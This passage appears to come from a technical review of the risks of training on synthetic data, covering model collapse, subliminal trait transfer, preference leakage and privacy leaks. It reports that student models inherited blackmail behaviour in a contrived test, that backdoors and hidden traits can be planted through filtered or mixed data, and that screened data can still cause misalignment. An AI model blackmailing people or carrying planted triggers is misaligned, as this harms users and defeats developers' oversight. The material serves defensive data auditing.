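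The method ranked collections by degree of contamination even when the text came from a family of models it had not encountered. However, the tests were small and used text from small models after a single generation. Contamination did not reduce the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on the data, so the researchers could not show that removing synthetic text would help. Removing more text than was synthetic risked making the model worse.

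Developers of simulations have an easier task because they can label their data when they create it, as SDialog does. The labels don't help if someone copies the text without them.

### How well the assumptions fit current practice

The experiments with the worst results assume that developers delete all earlier data and train only on the latest model's output. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that companies training large models instead keep old data, add new real data and filter out poor text. Their datasets have also grown. Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for the first Llama models, 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3. Large laboratories already hold copies of the web from before language models were common. Under these conditions, Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic rise in error, but they expect models to lose some rare cases, and leave open how many and how quickly.

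Training each generation on all the data accumulated so far is not fully realistic, because a developer may not be able to afford it. If each generation instead trains on a fixed-size sample of that data, test error appears to level off in experiments, but Schaeffer and colleagues know of no mathematical proof that it must.

The synthetic share of the web is an important unknown in these forecasts. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company's models generated about 100 billion words a day. Schaeffer and colleagues cite an estimate that this was about a thousandth of all the words people produced. Much of that text stayed in private conversations, so we can't tell from the figure what share of web pages came from models. Wu and colleagues cite studies that found generated text on the web, in benchmark datasets and in the answers of paid human annotators,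 so data bought as human can be partly synthetic too.

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, call collapse inevitable without real data and generally irreversible. The first claim fits the theory of models that train repeatedly on only their own output, and *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves it for a simplified language model. The second claim is too strong for developers who have kept their original data, because they can train a new model on it.

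Small simulation projects may fit the pessimistic assumptions more closely than large laboratories do. A team with a new product has no real conversations to keep in its training data. If its latest assistant also plays the customers, and the team trains only on the newest batch, it replaces its data in the way that caused the worst results. Keeping every earlier batch, using a fixed model for the customers and checking results with code mainly limit the growth of errors. But a kind of customer missing from the first simulation will probably stay missing until the team adds it by hand or collects conversations with real users.

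## Errors and traits passed from the generating model to the trained one

A student model can pick up its teacher's faults in a single round of training, whereas model collapse develops over several generations. A careful reader can find some of these faults in the data, such as a false fact, a stereotype, a stock phrase or a simulated customer who starts answering like an assistant. Other traits pass to the student through text that would look normal to a reader.

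### Faults that a reader can see

Different kinds of visible faults need different checks. A developer can catch an invented fact, even one that several documents repeat, by comparing it with the event log. Biases and stock phrases often show up only in counts over many items, such as counts of the adjectives used for women and men in the *Tag-First* personas. Simple filters, such as a limit on the length of a customer's messages, can catch some of the cases where the model slips out of its role.

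Deleting the faulty items may not be enough, however. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, an informal research update, examines traits that Gemini models pass on through training data, including "date confusion", in which the model disputes that the year is 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. The researchers trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model, varying only the source of the replies. The trained model showed both traits when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the replies, but not when they came from the Olmo dataset, which was built using other companies' models.

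The researchers then looked for the replies responsible. A reply mentioned a date for 734 of the prompts. Deleting these prompts from the Gemini-written data had almost no effect on date confusion, but replacing Gemini's replies to them with those from the Olmo dataset eliminated the confusion. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led to role-play. The cause is still unclear. Milder versions of the behaviour may have remained in other replies, or the student may have generalised from the overall character of Gemini's writing.

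A developer who finds a bad habit in a teacher model's replies should have another model answer the same prompts, rather than only delete the bad replies. This won't remove every trait. Expressions of distress after repeated criticism, for example, depended on the choice of prompts and hardly at all on the teacher.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that has nothing to do with it. They called this *subliminal learning*, and their paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure with open models:

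1. A prompt tells the teacher that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts as the same model as the teacher but never receives the prompt about the animal.
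5. They ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on datasets of 10,000 lists each and tested it by asking 50 questions 100 times each. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in up to 50.4% of answers when training and testing both used Qwen's default system prompt (the instructions given before a conversation), and in up to 97.9% when both used a prompt that called the model ChatGPT.

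Students that train on numbers from an ordinary teacher do not acquire the preference, so number lists alone do not cause it. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), the effect also disappeared when Cloud's group shuffled the numbers within each reply. A later study by Simon Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the effect to a few positions in the lists where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. When the researchers left these positions out of training, the transfer mostly stopped.

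The signal may take different forms in different models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced every number in the lists with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher used each number. The new lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but 5% to 36% in the larger OLMo models.

#### The argument from shared starting weights

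Cloud's group also gave a mathematical argument for why unrelated data can carry a trait. A simplified version assumes that the teacher and the student both start with weights θ₀, and that a small change d gives the teacher its trait. For an input x, let f(θ, x) be the model's output and J the matrix that describes how this output changes with the weights. The teacher's output is then approximately

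f(θ₀ + d, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + Jd.

If training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs, the student's first small step is s = ηJᵀJd, where η is a positive step size. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · s = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. Learning to continue number lists as the teacher does can also move the student towards the teacher's preference for wolves. The result covers only a small first step and does not predict how strong the trait will become. It also doesn't apply when the student and teacher started from different weights, because their J matrices differ. Cloud's group found no transfer between such models.

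#### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues tested this limit with thousands of training runs, mostly on models with 160 million parameters. They counted how many students named the target animal with a higher probability than every control student did, and measured the increase among those students:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them (percentage points) |
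|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All these shares are well above chance, so shared starting weights are not strictly necessary, but the effect is far weaker without them. With larger models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction. A Qwen student of an OLMo teacher that favored cats mentioned them in 1.2% of its answers, compared with 2.0% before training. Using a teacher from another model family is therefore a sensible precaution for data such as numbers, but it is less reliable for ordinary text, which can express a preference in more ways. Tang and colleagues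 cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered prose.

Transfer also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Transfer was strongest with a medium number of added weights and disappeared when they trained the whole model, so they call it an artifact of LoRA. That conclusion is too broad, because Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model.

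#### Testing the student

Reading the number lists would not reveal the preference for wolves, so developers have to test the trained model as well as the data, under conditions that resemble its training. Among the students trained with Qwen's default system prompt, the highest rate of wolf answers fell from 50.4% to 13.1% when the researchers tested them without a system prompt. A developer who tests a support assistant only without a system prompt could miss a trait that appears when the company's own prompt is in place.

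The test should also cover related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students often acquire both the teacher's trait and similar ones. Nief and colleagues noticed that some students of wolf-loving teachers named the wolverine. A search for the exact word "wolf" would miss or miscount these answers.

Two newer methods look for unknown traits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) searches for the prompt that best explains a dataset, which could reveal the teacher's instructions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) compares the change in the student's weights with directions that represent particular words, so it does not need the data. Both could help a developer who has received a dataset or a model from someone else.

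### Mixing and filtering the data

Mixing in data from a teacher without the trait often weakens the transfer. In Schrodi's study, the transfer almost stopped when 25% of the data came from an unbiased teacher. But mixing in clean data can also have the opposite effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned examples which teach a model almost nothing by themselves can produce a backdoor when mixed with similar clean examples. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In a harmless example, the behaviour was answering in German. A student trained on the poisoned data alone never did this, but after training on the mixture it did so up to 72% of the time when the trigger was present, and never without it.

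Researchers at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Their experiments used small models and data built for the purpose, so they do not show how often this happens by accident. They do show that a developer cannot judge each part of a dataset separately and assume that the mixture is safe.

Leaving data out of training can create a trait. In a preliminary experiment, Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used lists of random numbers and no teacher model. They calculated which numbers would push a model towards or away from a given animal, then excluded some of them from training. This changed the animal that the model named as its favourite. Ordinary quality filters do not select numbers in this way, but the result means that a dataset from a random source is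 not necessarily neutral.

Clarke and colleagues warn that when a student model learns from several teachers that each cover a different subject, it may show one teacher's trait only in that teacher's subject, where a general test would miss it. Splitting the prompts of each kind among several teachers should make this less likely, although nobody has tested that approach on simulated conversations.

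Tracing a trait to its source requires a record of where each item came from, like the one SDialog saves with every dialogue. With such records, a developer can remove one teacher's items, or have another model rewrite them, then train again and see whether the trait disappears. This information is safer in a separate field than in the text the student trains on. Clarke and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, removing templates and tags that identify the generating model before mixing sources, because these could act as triggers.

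### Preference leakage

Inherited habits can also distort the measurement of a student's quality. Many projects use one language model to write the training data and the same model, or a close relative, to judge the results. The judge may then favour the student for resembling its teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured this effect as follows:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts.
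2. The researchers trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. They used base models as students, to avoid habits that a model might have picked up in earlier assistant training.
3. The students answered the questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the two benchmarks that MATRIX's developers also used.
4. The three teachers acted as judges and chose the better answer in each pair.

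If WR(i, j) is the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i, the average of the two judges' verdicts on that student is A_i = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2. The preference leakage score for the pair is

½ [(WR(i, i) − A_i) / A_i + (WR(j, j) − A_j) / A_j].

Suppose two students are equally good, but each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other 40%. The average for each student is 50%, and the score is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%. The averages over the two benchmarks were:

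| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B as student | Qwen2.5 14B as student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If the bias is the same on both sides, a score of 23.6% means each judge gives its own student about 62% of the wins. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two similar models. However, GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias when compared with each other. The score measures disagreement between judges, not which of them is closer to human opinion.

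The effect became weaker as the relationship between the teacher and the judge became more distant. Li and colleagues tested this with the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, or with new students in the second row:

| Relationship between teacher and judge | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% or 22.3%, depending on the prompts |
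| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Models from different series of the same family | 2.8% |

The score also rose as the related teacher's answers made up more of the training data, and the researchers found no threshold below which the effect disappeared. The effect was smallest for questions with definite answers, such as maths problems, and larger for writing and programming.

Style seems to be an important carrier. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers when asked, but a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. (This experiment used a newer Gemini model as the judge, so its starting score differs from the one in the table.)

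Rewriting does not reliably fix this, though. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on comparisons that people had already judged, measuring how much more often it wrongly favoured its related student models than their rivals. The difference was 17.8 percentage points before paraphrasing and 18.7 after. Adjusting GPT-4's scores using a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3.

A judge from an unrelated model family is a better starting point. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses one judge to produce training labels and another for the final evaluation, but notes that both may have learned from similar pretraining data. A sample of human judgements can reveal biases the two judges share. When the result is a booking or a database change, code can check it regardless of style.

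The judge used during training also needs to be independent of the teacher. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hidden traits can pass to a student through a judge's scores. A developer who replaces the teacher but still uses a closely related model to assign rewards may therefore not have removed the trait.

### Personal data in simulated records

Companies simulate support calls partly to avoid copying real ones, but the generating model can still reproduce personal data that it memorised in training or received as an example. The risk is lowest when the model invents customers from a short description. It is higher when developers have fine-tuned simulated users on real messages or based agents' personas on real profiles.

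#### Copying from examples and training data

Giving the model real documents as examples is especially risky. In *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text*, Zhao and Field (2025) gave a small model (1.3 billion parameters) three real court cases and had it write a new one. Half of the generated passages contained at least one identifying detail from the examples. When the researchers listed the real details in the prompt and supplied fictional ones for the new case, the share fell to 3.3%. It fell to zero in their tests when they also blocked the model from producing the real names and numbers, although an unusual spelling could still get through. A more capable model might follow the instruction to use fictional details more reliably.

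With names blocked, the passages still resembled the real cases. They scored 0.36 on a common measure of overlap, where 1 means identical wording, compared with 0.43 without any protection. A reader who knows a case could recognise it from the events.

Fine-tuning creates a similar risk. *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted five invented records, with names, addresses and other details, 100 times each in a set of medical notes. A model trained on the notes without formal privacy protection reproduced three of the five records in its synthetic notes. Real records rarely occur 100 times, so this is a severe test and doesn't show how often models usually reproduce them.

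Synthetic text can reveal something about a person even if it copies no details. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on film reviews and on news articles, then used it to write synthetic versions of each. They tried to determine whether a given record had been in the training data using only the synthetic text. One method estimates the record's probability from counts of word sequences in that text.

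The attacks scored 0.71 for the reviews and 0.66 for the news, where the score is the probability that an attack ranks a record from the training data above one that was not in it. Guessing would score 0.5. For medical data, just learning that someone's record was included could reveal that the person was a patient. The researchers had repeated the test records to make them easier to detect. A record had to occur about eight times as often to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model itself, so publishing only the text is safer than also publishing the model.

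#### Telling leaks from coincidences

Scanning the output for names and phone numbers is a useful first check, but it cannot show whether a number was leaked or invented. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) reports detectable personal data in 0.5% to 1.2% of its synthetic samples and notes that not all of this data came from the private source.

*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish details copied from the records the generator received from details that match real records for other reasons. The developer randomly sets aside part of the real records and gives the generator only the rest. A program then looks for rare details, such as a phone number that belongs to one customer, that occur in both the real and the synthetic data. Any match with the records set aside must come from chance or from the model's earlier training. In a financial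 dataset, 271 of 763 matches were such "phantoms".

If the developer sets aside half of the records, a generator that learned nothing from the other half should match both halves about equally often. With 100 matches, a split of 80 to 20 would be strong evidence of a leak, while 52 to 48 would not. Coincidental matches can still cause harm, because a customer whose real number appears in a test message may receive calls. Replacing phone numbers and email addresses with ones reserved for examples avoids this.

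*Differential privacy* limits leaks during generation. It adds random noise so that including one person's record can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. A small ε gives strong protection. Zhao and Field tested a version with ε = 8, and 1.6% of the generated passages contained an identifying detail from the training data. The formal guarantee at that setting is weak, because e⁸ is almost 3,000. Zhao and Field also note that this kind of training can greatly reduce text quality. Amin and colleagues tested differentially private generators too and found that most of the remaining matches were phantoms. Their audit requires only the real and synthetic records, so a company can run it on data from any generator if it sets some real records aside before generation begins.
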